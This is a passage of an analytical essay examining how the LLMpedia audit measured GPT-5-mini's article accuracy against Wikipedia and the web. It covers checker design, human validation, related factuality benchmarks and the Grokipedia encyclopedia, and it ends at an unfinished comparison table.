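Even so, the argument gives a reason to expect more errors in a random LLMpedia article than in the answer to an average question. The theorem weights questions by how often they come up, so Einstein counts for much more than a councillor, while an encyclopedia gives each of them one article. A check against Wikipedia would class most of the resulting errors as unverifiable rather than false, because a fact that hardly anyone has written down is unlikely to be in Wikipedia.

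## How far the verdicts depend on the checker

Whether a mistake counts as false or unverifiable also depends on the checker's instructions. Saeed and Razniewski changed those instructions when they revised their paper. The false rate for one set of 1,000 articles, apparently the same articles in both versions, fell from 8.4% to 0.8%.

### The same articles, checked twice

The table compares the two versions' rates for GPT-5-mini, using Wikipedia as the reference text.

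| | Random sample, first version | Random sample, revised version | Most-edited titles, first version | Most-edited titles, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 74.7% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| False rate | 9.8% | 1.2% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Unverifiable rate | 15.5% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 13.2% |

In the random sample, both the subjects and the checking changed. GPT-5-mini's run grew from about 741,000 articles to just over a million, and Saeed and Razniewski drew a new sample from it. Most of the added subjects are far from Vannevar Bush, so the share at least five links away from him rose from about half to two thirds, which by itself would lower the true rate.

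The most-edited titles make a cleaner comparison because the 1,000 articles GPT-5-mini wrote on them, for the comparison with Grokipedia, are almost certainly the same texts in both versions of the paper. In each version they average 2,016 words, with a median of 1,958, and have the same scores for similarity to Wikipedia's wording. Chance can't explain the change, because an average over 1,000 articles should be accurate to within about a point.

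With the revised checking, the false rate for these articles fell by 7.6 points, while the unverifiable rate rose by 5.6 and the true rate by 2.0. The revision removed nine tenths of the refutations but hardly changed how many claims counted as true. The random sample's true rate is therefore probably lower because its subjects are more obscure, and its false rate is probably lower mostly because of the checker.

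### Silence is never refutation

The revised instructions don't let the checker call a claim refuted just because the reference text doesn't mention it. Suppose an article claims that a singer released a certain album in 2004. If Wikipedia has a full list of the singer's albums and this one isn't on it, the album probably doesn't exist, but the checker has to call the claim unverifiable.

Saeed and Razniewski also fixed a bug in the software that reads the checker's answers, but it involved 2.3% of refuted verdicts, far too few to explain the change.

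The rule suits obscure subjects, because a short Wikipedia article leaves out most of what is true about a village. It suits famous subjects less well, because their articles can be very long, and a major event missing from one may well be invented. The false rate of 1.2% is therefore best understood as the share of claims that Wikipedia openly contradicts. If those refutations are sound, at least 1.2% of the claims are wrong.

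The rule also changes how the models compare with each other. The next table has the rates for articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, averaged over the three personas.

| | False, first version | False, revised version | Unverifiable, first version | Unverifiable, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.9% | 0.8% | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.1% | 2.3% | 11.3% | 24.9% |
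| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 35.1% |

In the first version, Llama's false rate was 13 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, and their unverifiable rates were less than three points apart. In the revised version, their false rates are less than two points apart, and Llama's unverifiable rate is 12 points higher. Llama first seemed to get many facts wrong, but after the revision it seemed instead to write about things Wikipedia doesn't cover. Its true rate was 16 points below GPT-5-mini's in the first version and 14 points below in the revised one. The revised figures come from fewer articles, so only the broad pattern is reliable, but it suggests that the checker's instructions affect the true rate much less than the split between false and unverifiable.

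The looser checker was probably wrong about many of the claims it refuted. But it refuted almost four times as many claims from Llama as from GPT-5-mini, and random errors shouldn't produce a gap that large. Some of the claims that moved to "unverifiable" are therefore probably real mistakes.

Saeed and Razniewski's trials of different writing settings probably used the old instructions, because their rates are the same in both versions and the false rate for the settings they chose was 4.5%, far above 0.8%. The eight trials can still be compared with each other, but the 89.5% true rate for the chosen settings may not be comparable with the main audit's 68.4%. Under the silence rule, some of the extra errors that came with longer reasoning might count as unverifiable.

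### A human check of 99 claims

To test the checker, Saeed and Razniewski showed one human annotator 33 claims from each verdict category, along with the evidence and the checker's verdict. The annotator either agreed with the verdict or chose a different one.

| Checker's verdict | Claims | Annotator agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33 | 29 | 87.9% |
| Refuted | 33 | 27 | 81.8% |
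| Unverifiable | 33 | 31 | 93.9% |

The annotator judged 37 of the 99 claims to be supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. That is only four more supported claims than the checker found, so Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the checker's mistakes largely cancel out and the overall rates are sound.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A third of the claims in this sample were refuted, enough that wrongly refuted claims can make up for wrongly supported ones. In the real audit only 1.2% were refuted, which is far too few for that.

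Saeed and Razniewski don't give a corrected estimate, so we calculated the one in the table below by applying each agreement rate to that verdict's real share of the claims.

| Checker's verdict | Share of claims in the audit | Confirmed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 68.4% | 60.1% | 8.3% |
| Refuted | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Unverifiable | 30.5% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The corrected true rate is at least 60.1%, and would be about 62% if every claim rejected from the other two rows was in fact supported. That range is six to eight points below the published rate.

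The false rate is much less certain. It depends mainly on the four "supported" verdicts that the annotator rejected, which stand for 8.3% of all claims in the audit. If Wikipedia was silent on all four, the false rate stays at about 1%. If Wikipedia contradicted all four, it is about 9%. (It would be 11% if the two rejected "unverifiable" verdicts were also contradictions.)

Both estimates are rough. With only 33 claims, the real agreement rate for "supported" verdicts could easily be from 73% to 95%. At 73%, only about half of all claims would be confirmed as supported. The annotator also saw the checker's verdict before deciding, which tends to make people agree with it.

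The published figures also contradict each other, because an annotator who agreed with 27 refutations can't have a total of 24. One simple way to reconcile them is to assume that the annotator agreed with only 24 refutations and changed all four rejected "supported" verdicts to "unverifiable". This is a guess about where the mistake lies, but it would make the corrected false rate about 1%.

A smaller check, of claims that the checker had compared with web pages, has a similar problem. It covers ten claims per verdict, so agreement for each verdict can only be a multiple of 10%, yet one of the rates is 93.3%. That figure would fit 28 agreements out of all 30 claims, but the annotator marked 13 claims "supported" where the checker had marked ten, so they must have disagreed on at least three.

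Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter human check in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They trained a small Llama model with five methods meant to make models more accurate, then scored its long answers with VeriScore. Two of the researchers separately judged 300 of the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on only 78% of the claims they both judged, so even careful people often disagree about whether evidence supports a claim.

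Where the two researchers agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore's true rates are therefore probably too low, whereas the annotator's verdicts suggest that LLMpedia's true rate is too high. When the evidence was Wikipedia instead of web search results, the mistakes went in both directions, with the researchers confirming 76% of the "supported" verdicts and 78% of the "unsupported" ones. The size and direction of the error change with the checker and the evidence, so there doesn't seem to be a standard correction for automatic checkers.

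### The FActScore comparison

Saeed and Razniewski also ran FActScore on some of GPT-5-mini's writing, and it marked 89.8% of the facts as supported. They call this "broadly consistent" with their own results, though only partly comparable. In their companion paper, they cite FActScore and the human check as validation of the checker, but acknowledge that some error remains.

FActScore has no separate label for unverifiable facts, so its result should be compared with LLMpedia's true rate, not its precision. FActScore's result of 89.8% is 21 points above the 68.4% for the random sample and almost equal to the 90% on MMLU. If the two methods had checked the same articles, their results would seriously conflict over whether there is a gap between article accuracy and test scores.

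The paper describes the material as "some sample" in one place and "a sampled article" in another, so we can't tell whether it was more than one article. A single article would tell us very little. GPT-5-mini's articles on famous subjects often score around 90% under LLMpedia's own checker.

FActScore could also give the same article a higher score, because it splits the whole text into very small facts, many of them easy to get right. "Vannevar Bush was an engineer" and "Vannevar Bush was American" count as two. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the assumptions behind the score. One is that every fact is equally important, so someone's nationality counts as much as the date of a little-known appointment. Others are that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

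To make the comparison useful, researchers would need to run both methods on a few hundred articles from the random sample and publish the two verdicts for each claim.

### Which claims get checked

LLMpedia's checker extracts at most ten claims per article, which makes the score of any one page very imprecise. Suppose Wikipedia supports 70% of the facts in an article. If the checker picked ten at random, the page would score 50% or lower about one time in seven, and 90% or higher about as often. These errors even out in the average over 567 articles, but they matter to someone looking up a single page on LLMpedia's website.

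The checker, a language model, chooses the ten claims itself. In a biography, it will probably favour prominent ones, such as the person's birthplace and main job, and this bias wouldn't even out across articles. Wikipedia is more likely to cover these facts than the names in a long list of associates. If the checker does favour them, the actual rate for whole articles is lower than the audit suggests. Saeed and Razniewski could test this by extracting every claim from a few articles.

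Claim extraction also varies between runs. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. LLMpedia's checker may therefore have extracted some different claims from the most-edited titles the second time, but this is unlikely to have removed nine tenths of the refutations.

Some of the text that VeriScore extracts as claims doesn't claim anything. From a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles such as "One Moment More" and marked them as supported. It also counts some claims more than once. From another biography, it twice extracted the statement that the subject was a community leader, and counted it both times. Both researchers who checked the 300 claims judged 24 of them not to be real claims.

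Other claims are true but irrelevant. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information, then described what garden designers do. VeriScore gave it credit for statements such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens." Removing irrelevant claims lowered the true rate of the long biographies by four to seven points. Irrelevance is probably less of a problem for LLMpedia, where every claim must name the article's subject. But a claim that names the subject can still be padding, like many of the links that GPT-5-mini adds to meet its quota.

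Splitting a sentence into claims can also change its meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that the resulting claims may be true without accurately representing the original text. For example, LLMpedia's article on Nupedia mentions comparisons with GitHub, "then still nascent", although GitHub didn't exist yet. If the checker reduced this to "Nupedia has been compared with GitHub", the claim being checked would no longer contain the mistake.

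It isn't clear that finer splitting improves verdicts overall. *CREDENCE* (2026) compared an automatic checker's verdicts on whole claims with its verdicts after FActScore-style splitting, using four datasets. Splitting raised accuracy by about 14 points on average, with gains on three of the four. But on all four, it made the checker less reliable at scoring true claims higher than false ones.

### Wikipedia or the web

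The choice of evidence can matter even more. Amatya and colleagues used the same model to check the same biographies twice, first against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. For the original Llama model, the true rate was 35.1% with the web and 14.0% with Wikipedia. Nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, but Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web did.

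The choice of evidence also affected the ranking. Two of the five training methods scored below the original model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia, though only one of those two gains was statistically significant. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence affected the scores more than changing the training method did.

LLMpedia's most-edited titles show the opposite pattern, with a true rate of 86.0% against Wikipedia but 76.3% against web pages. The main reason is probably how each project searches. VeriScore runs a separate web search for each claim and reads ten results. LLMpedia searches only for the subject's name and uses at most three pages from approved sites, so its checker sees much less of the web. LLMpedia's checker also reads the whole Wikipedia article, whereas Amatya and colleagues' checker saw only short passages that seemed to match the claim. Wikipedia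 also covers its most-edited subjects at length, which isn't true of many people in FActScore's list.

Searching the web separately for each claim would probably move many of LLMpedia's unverifiable claims to "supported". It would also bring back the bias that searching by subject name avoids, because a search for a specific false claim may find a page that repeats it, including pages written by language models. Any rise in the true rate would therefore come partly from better coverage and partly from weaker evidence, and someone would have to check the pages to determine how much came from each.

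### Mistakes in the verdicts

Even with the right evidence, a checker may choose the wrong verdict, commonly by taking a side when the evidence doesn't justify it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this with AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims whose evidence and verdicts people had already compiled. The checkers could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

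A panel of three language models, deciding by majority vote, judged 35 claims that had insufficient evidence. It labeled 24 of them correctly, called five conflicting, and called the other six (17%) supported or refuted. The sample is very small, but if LLMpedia's checker makes the same mistake, some of its "supported" verdicts are for claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. This might explain some of the four "supported" verdicts that the annotator rejected.

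The panel also took a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence included a refutation for healthy people and a caution about long use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. LLMpedia has no verdict for conflicting evidence, so its checker has to put such a claim in one of the other three groups.

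Xu also found that the wording of the instructions made a large difference. Four newer models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting cases when the instructions only named the four verdicts, but on 21% to 48% when the instructions explained the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples. LLMpedia's false rate fell after a similar change that clarified when to avoid a definite verdict.

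Checkers can also be too reluctant to refute a claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes claims that the evidence traced to satirical or invented news sites. The human verdict was "refuted", but the checker didn't refute them, on the grounds that the evidence didn't discuss the events themselves. Whether this is a mistake depends on the rules, and LLMpedia's silence rule might well require that result.

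Other mistakes are harder to defend. In five cases from the same work, the checker correctly concluded in its written reasoning that a claim was refuted, but gave "supported" as its final verdict. Two of these claims contained a negation, such as "is incapable of", which may have caused the error. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) found checkers that had the right evidence but answered "false" because the evidence was worded differently from the claim.

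A checker may also make the same factual errors as the writer. In another example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave Steve Carell as the voice of Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. A larger Qwen model, checking from memory, marked the answer correct and called it "a well-documented fact". It changed its verdict after a web search returned Johnny Depp's name. LLMpedia's writer and checker are both OpenAI models, so they may share some errors. The checker always has a reference text, which should make it rely less on memory, but a very small model like GPT-4.1-nano may not always follow the text closely. Repeating the audit with a stronger checker from another company would show how much this affects the verdicts.

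Short-answer tests can have similar problems when a language model does the grading. Amatya and colleagues graded the same answers with GPT-4o and then with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, up to a third of the grades changed, and the original Llama model's score rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. On SimpleQA, no model's score changed by more than 0.4 points, though the best of them got only about 5% right. MMLU's answers are single letters, so it doesn't need a grading model. When LLMpedia is compared with MMLU, uncertainty about the checker therefore affects only LLMpedia's score.

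## What the unverifiable claims are

The checker's mistakes could lower LLMpedia's true rate by six to eight points, but the unverifiable claims create much more uncertainty. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supports 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims and contradicts 1.2%. The other 30.5% are unverifiable. The share of all claims that are true could therefore range from 68.4%, if the model invented every unverifiable claim, to about 99%, if they are all facts that Wikipedia omits.

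### How many would have to be true

If *t* is the share of unverifiable claims that are true, then:

accuracy = true rate + *t* × unverifiable rate

With the paper's revised rates (68.4% true and 30.5% unverifiable), the articles would match the 90% on MMLU if (90 − 68.4) ÷ 30.5, or 71%, of the unverifiable claims were true. With the rates in the first version (74.7% and 15.5%), 99% of them would have to be true. The articles' accuracy couldn't exceed 90.2% on those earlier rates, so it was almost certainly below the MMLU score. The revised rates are not enough to tell whether there is a gap.

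The share that would have to be true also depends on the subjects.

| Sample of GPT-5-mini's articles | True rate | Unverifiable rate | Unverifiable claims that must be true to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's most-edited titles | 86.0% | 13.3% | 30% |
| Three links from Bush | 80.3% | 19.1% | 51% |
| Random sample | 68.4% | 30.5% | 71% |
| Six links from Bush | 56.0% | 43.0% | 79% |

For famous subjects, the articles would match the MMLU score even if most of the unverifiable claims were false. For subjects six links from Bush, about four in five of these claims would have to be true, and models recall facts about obscure subjects less reliably. In the random sample, the human annotator's corrections to the checker raise the share that would have to be true from 71% to about 75%.

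### "Silence, not error"

Saeed and Razniewski describe the model's main failure as "silence, not error" and the gap as "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". Both descriptions require nearly all the unverifiable claims to be true. The checker refuted so few claims that if only one in 25 of the unverifiable ones is false, they contain as many errors as the checker found. If one in four is false, about 9% of all the claims are false, roughly seven times the published rate of false claims.

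The main argument for "silence" is that precision stays high, even far from Bush. The model is right on 97% of the claims that Wikipedia confirms or contradicts. If the unverifiable claims were just as accurate, about 98% of all claims would be true.

However, the claims that can be settled using Wikipedia aren't a random sample, because GPT-5-mini has probably seen the relevant facts in training, perhaps many times. It had fewer chances to learn facts that Wikipedia leaves out, so high precision on the claims Wikipedia settles is only weak evidence of high precision on the rest.

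The annotator agreed with 31 of 33 "unverifiable" verdicts, but that doesn't help either, because it only confirms that the reference text doesn't show whether those claims are true. The more cautious wording in the companion paper's abstract, "the evidence cannot tell", fits the data better.

### Checking against the web

A second reference text could settle some of the unverifiable claims. Saeed and Razniewski also had the checker compare the random sample with curated web pages. The software found usable pages for 779 of the 1,000 subjects. These pages supported 56.5% of the claims, refuted 0.7% and left 42.8% unverifiable.

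These rates don't show how many of the claims that couldn't be verified against Wikipedia are true. Of the 779 subjects, 311 have no Wikipedia article. The software also blocks Wikipedia and its copies, so a claim that Wikipedia supports can be unverifiable on the web.

Removing the 311 subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover leaves 468 that it does. Their true rate against web pages works out to 55.8%, compared with 57.6% for the 311. The 11-point difference between covered and uncovered subjects therefore disappears when the checker uses web pages for both groups instead of a different reference text for each.

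Part of this comes from subjects that were dropped because the software found no pages for them. It found pages for 83% of the covered subjects and 72% of the others. Counting every claim about the dropped subjects as unverifiable produces a gap of about five points.

To learn more about the unverifiable claims, Saeed and Razniewski could pool the two sources and count a claim as supported if either one supports it. The published totals don't show how many claims both sources support. If web pages support only claims that Wikipedia also supports, the pooled rate stays at 68.4%. If they mostly support claims that Wikipedia doesn't, it could be close to 99%. If support from the two sources were independent, it would be about 86%. The real figure is probably lower than 86%, because well-known facts tend to appear in both places.

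Pooling the sources wouldn't require any new checking, because nearly 13,000 claims in LLMpedia's public audit have already been checked against each source. On the page about the computational linguistics meeting, pooling raises the share of supported claims from four in ten to nine in ten.

Even the pooled rate would be a minimum, since LLMpedia uses no more than three web pages per subject. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) introduce BeQu, a test in which a model lists everything it knows about a subject and the list is checked against the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. For 100 of the subjects, they estimated that even 20 documents contain only 55% of the information in 50, and 41% of the information in 200.

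A typical Wikipedia article is too short to confirm much. For BeQu, Giordano and Razniewski picked 10,000 articles at random, leaving out very short ones. The median length was 311 words, and a few long articles raised the average to 623. GPT-5-mini's first 120,000 articles for LLMpedia averaged 885 words. If LLMpedia's subjects are at all similar to those in this sample, GPT-5-mini often writes more than Wikipedia does. Even a perfectly accurate 885-word article would then contain many claims that a 311-word article couldn't support.

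A claim that is missing from Wikipedia could easily be true and recorded elsewhere. A language model extracted about 17 facts from the average Wikipedia article in BeQu and 94 from the web search results on the same subject. Some of the 94 will be repeats, and about a fifth of the web documents are from Wikipedia or its sister site Wikidata.

The most direct test would be for people to research a random sample of the unverifiable claims, using search engines and libraries. With 300 claims, they could estimate what share is true, to within about five percentage points either way. That would narrow the range of possible accuracy for the articles from 30 points to about three, plus whatever share of the claims nobody could settle.

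### A few articles may hold most of them

On famous subjects, the unverifiable claims seem concentrated in a few articles. Saeed and Razniewski report an average unverifiable rate of about 13% for Wikipedia's most-edited titles, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points across articles. If every claim were equally likely to be unverifiable, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points with ten claims per article.

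The larger figure is close to the maximum possible for an average of 13%. It would fit a pattern in which all ten claims are unverifiable in about a tenth of the articles and almost none are unverifiable in the rest.

These titles are among the most heavily edited on Wikipedia, so a fault in the reference text seems more likely than Wikipedia covering none of the ten claims. For example, some pages consist mostly of tables, which may be lost when software converts the page to plain text. The unverifiable rate of Grokipedia's articles varies almost as widely on the same titles, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 31 points, which suggests that the cause lies more in the titles or their reference texts than in GPT-5-mini.

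If so, this fault, rather than obscure knowledge or invention, makes many of these claims unverifiable, and they are probably about as accurate as the model's other claims on famous subjects. Someone could test this by opening the Wikipedia pages for the articles in which every claim is unverifiable. Saeed and Razniewski don't report the spread for the random sample, so the fault may explain much less of its 30.5%.

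### What the GPTKB audits add

GPTKB, the project from Razniewski's group that collects a model's facts as triples, has produced three collections from successively newer models. Its audits are useful here because they divide the unsettled cases more finely than LLMpedia does. In the latest version, a triple gets one of four labels:

- **True**: web sources directly support it, as with (Calusa Beach, located in, Monroe County).
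- **Plausible**: it is consistent with the sources, but none of them states it.
- **Implausible**: it doesn't fit the sources. One example gives a railway station's "distance from" another station without any distance.
- **False**: the sources contradict it. One example gives unemployment as the main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, a book about how wages are determined.

"True" and "false" roughly match LLMpedia's "supported" and "refuted", and the other two together roughly match "unverifiable".

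| Version and model | Judge | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB, GPT-4o-mini | Automatic | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5, GPT-4.1 | Automatic | 75.5% | 5.0% | not used | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 | Automatic | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 | Human | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

In the first GPTKB, 61% of the triples were merely plausible, which is twice LLMpedia's unverifiable rate. Hu and colleagues also ran the same kind of check on larger models, with sets of about 20,000 subjects each. Web results confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of those from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% of those from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o-mini's unconfirmed triples were mostly true facts that the web doesn't record, the larger models' confirmation rates shouldn't be so much higher. Many of those triples were therefore probably guesses, although some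 of the difference may arise because each model chose its own subjects.

Some were plainly invented, such as GPT-4o-mini's series of fictional characters with names like "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". The judge found no evidence for the existence of 17% of the subjects in the first GPTKB. A human judge put that figure at 2% for version 2.0, and at 4.6% among subjects that Wikidata doesn't list. In LLMpedia, such inventions mainly affect subjects without a Wikipedia article.

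Version 1.5 allows a comparison that LLMpedia doesn't, because GPT-4.1 has its own MMLU score. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 90.2%, about 15 points above the share of GPT-4.1's triples that proved true. The model produced these triples without the length and link quotas that LLMpedia imposes on its articles, so those quotas alone don't explain the gap between free recall and MMLU.

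The manual check in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the unverifiable claims. Of 100 triples from GPT-4.1, 75% were true, 14% were false, and 11% stayed undecided, mostly because parts of them made no sense. So more than half of the triples not found to be true were false. The sample is small, and the real false rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, but even 8% is far above LLMpedia's 1.2%.

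Version 2.0 seems to reverse this result, with 94.5% of triples true and only 2.0% false. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used a newer model, but also changed other things. The new collection has 1.6 million subjects instead of 6.1 million, so it may include fewer obscure ones. The model and the judge also get a short description of each subject, to distinguish subjects such as Munich the city and *Munich* the 2005 film.

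*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that when the automatic judge worked without the descriptions, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. Some of the claims that looked doubtful were therefore probably true but unclear out of context. The descriptions may also bias the judge in the model's favour, since the model wrote them.

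The search method also matters. Hu and colleagues compared three judges on triples from version 2.0, again without descriptions. One judge used a fixed search query for every triple, and the other two wrote their own queries.

| Judge | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed queries | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own queries | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, own queries | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

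The three judges roughly agree on how many triples are true, but the fixed-query judge labeled almost all of the rest false, while the other two labeled most of them plausible. The fixed-query judge's results are very close to those of the automatic audit of version 1.5, which also used a fixed form of search. Most of the apparent improvement from 75.5% to 92.8% may therefore come from the descriptions and the judge rather than the newer model.

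The human audit of version 2.0 is a little less certain than it appears in the table. One researcher judged all 200 triples, and a second judged 100 of them. They agreed on 90 of those 100, and the second researcher judged 90% true and 1% false.

In a smaller test to choose a model for version 2.0, Hu and colleagues had three OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini, list facts about 100 random subjects, then judged a sample by hand without descriptions. GPT-5-mini typically listed 33 facts per subject, and 70.5% of those sampled were true. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, typically listed eight, and 86.5% of those sampled were true. GPT-5-mini therefore gave roughly 23 true facts and ten others per subject, against seven and one for GPT-5-nano. The larger model gave more true facts, but it also listed many more beyond those it could recall reliably.

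GPT-5.1 had a true rate of 83.5% in this test and 94.5% in the main audit, where the human judge had descriptions. If descriptions raised GPT-5-mini's rate by the same 11 points, about 81% or 82% of its triples would count as true. If its articles were equally accurate, a little over 40% of LLMpedia's unverifiable claims would be true, well below the 71% needed to match the MMLU score. This estimate is rough because a list of triples isn't an article, the subjects were different, and a triple still needs a source to count as true. But it is based on the same model and a human judge's verdicts.

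### How human-written articles do on similar checks

An unverifiable rate of 30.5% is hard to interpret without knowing the rate for a good human-written encyclopedia. LLMpedia's audit doesn't include that comparison, but other research gives some idea of what the rate would be.

The closest comparison is *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, which found that about 27% of claims in the body of Wikipedia articles aren't supported by their cited sources. That is close to LLMpedia's 32%, which counts both refuted and unverifiable claims.

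The two checks differ in ways that make Wikipedia's claims easier to verify in some respects and harder in others. The Wikipedia check used the pages that editors had cited for each claim, which should make support easy to find. But editors often put one citation at the start or end of a paragraph, so the right source may be attached to a different sentence. Many articles also rely on books and paywalled journals, which the software couldn't read. A language model judged the claims, and even people judging the same claims agreed only moderately.

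Many of the unsupported claims in the biographies' opening sections gave dates and places of birth or death that the rest of the article didn't repeat. Such details are usually easy to confirm elsewhere. These results show that claims that fail this kind of check are often true. GPT-5-mini's unverifiable claims may not be as trustworthy, because the model writes without consulting a source, whereas a Wikipedia editor normally has one, even if the checker can't open it.

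As a different kind of control, Giordano and Razniewski put facts extracted from Wikipedia articles through BeQu's check, with the same articles among the reference texts. Every fact should have passed, but only 91.5% did. They then swapped details between subjects, for example giving one person another's birthplace, and only 2.2% of the altered facts passed.

BeQu's checker is therefore good at rejecting false claims but misses some true ones. With this checker, an encyclopedia that reproduced Wikipedia fact for fact would score about 91.5%, barely above the 90% on MMLU. The exact figure doesn't apply to LLMpedia, because BeQu's checker reads ten short passages per claim while LLMpedia's reads the whole Wikipedia article, and the human annotator found that LLMpedia's checker accepts too many claims. A similar control would still show how far below 100% a perfect article would score in LLMpedia's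 audit.

The reference text can also be wrong. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia and searched the rest of the site for contradictions. Their software flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The real rate could be between 1.6% and 5.0%, or higher if the software missed some. For example, according to one article, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a ducal title in 1515, but according to a table in another, the title was created 23 years earlier. In the paper's larger collection of contradictions, more than half were numerical, and many of those were off by one.

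Wikipedia thus contradicts itself more often than it contradicts GPT-5-mini, whose false rate is 1.2%. This doesn't mean the model is more accurate than Wikipedia, because Semnani and colleagues searched the whole site for each fact, while LLMpedia's checker reads only one article. A wider search would probably find more contradictions in the model's articles, but it would also produce more disputed verdicts. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported by Wikipedia in FEVEROUS, a widely used set of claims for testing fact-checking software.

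The missing control would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take Britannica's articles on subjects that Wikipedia also covers and have GPT-5-mini write articles of the same length on the same subjects. They would then extract ten claims from each article and have LLMpedia's checker compare them with Wikipedia. Suppose Wikipedia supported 80% of Britannica's claims and 70% of the model's. Since Britannica's claims are presumably almost all true, most of the unsupported 20% would be due to Wikipedia's omissions and the checker's mistakes. The ten-point difference would then be a better measure of the model's weakness than the 30% of its claims that Wikipedia didn't support.

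## AI-written encyclopedias and drafts in public use

GPT-5-mini wrote LLMpedia's articles without looking anything up, but most AI-written reference articles that people read come from software that can search the web first. Searching should help with facts a model can't recall, such as a village's founding date, and with anything that happened after its training. But the model can also make new kinds of mistakes when it searches, such as misreading a source or mixing up two people with the same name.

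The largest of these encyclopedias is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia.

### How Grokipedia works

xAI hasn't published its method. The fullest account comes from Musk, who described it on a podcast four days after the launch. According to PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, Musk's team told xAI's chatbot, Grok, to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Grok had to research the rest of the internet, fix mistakes and add context. Each article has a "fact-checked by Grok" label showing how many weeks ago the check took place, as EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, notes. The same chatbot therefore writes the articles and checks them.

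The articles fit Musk's account. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after the launch and found that much of the text derives from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) also describes most of the content as copied, rewritten or paraphrased. In February 2026, Saeed and Razniewski found an article whose published text included the software's exchanges with its own tools. Grokipedia's accuracy therefore doesn't measure what Grok can write from memory.

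Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles and passed six million by mid-January 2026. Readers can't edit articles directly, but they can suggest changes through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects each one. In the first few months, a decision typically took about three minutes.

Grok also proposes its own changes, and some are wrong. On 31 January 2026, it suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files. According to Columbia Journalism Review, files released the day before mentioned him several times.

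Editing on Grokipedia stopped on 24 April. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after that date and found no changes to their text. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, but its article still didn't mention the sale. Any sentence calling SpaceX privately held would have become false in June, even though the text hadn't changed.

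Grokipedia's updates resumed in late September. CHIP Online's Turkish news report *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) describes Grok as rechecking some entries and processing readers' suggestions again.

Grokipedia had about 6.7 million visits in June 2026, according to an outside estimate that DiResta and Robertson cite. Its mistakes can also reach people who never visit it, because other AI systems cite it in their answers. One analysis found about 356,000 such citations, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

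### The comparison with LLMpedia

Grokipedia also covers the 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia titles that GPT-5-mini wrote about from memory. For these articles, GPT-5-mini was instructed to imitate the structure of a typical Wikipedia article. Saeed and Razniewski checked both encyclopedias in the same way, against Wikipedia and against curated web pages.

| | LLMpedia, revised version | Grokipedia, revised version | Grokipedia, first version |
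|---|---|---|---|
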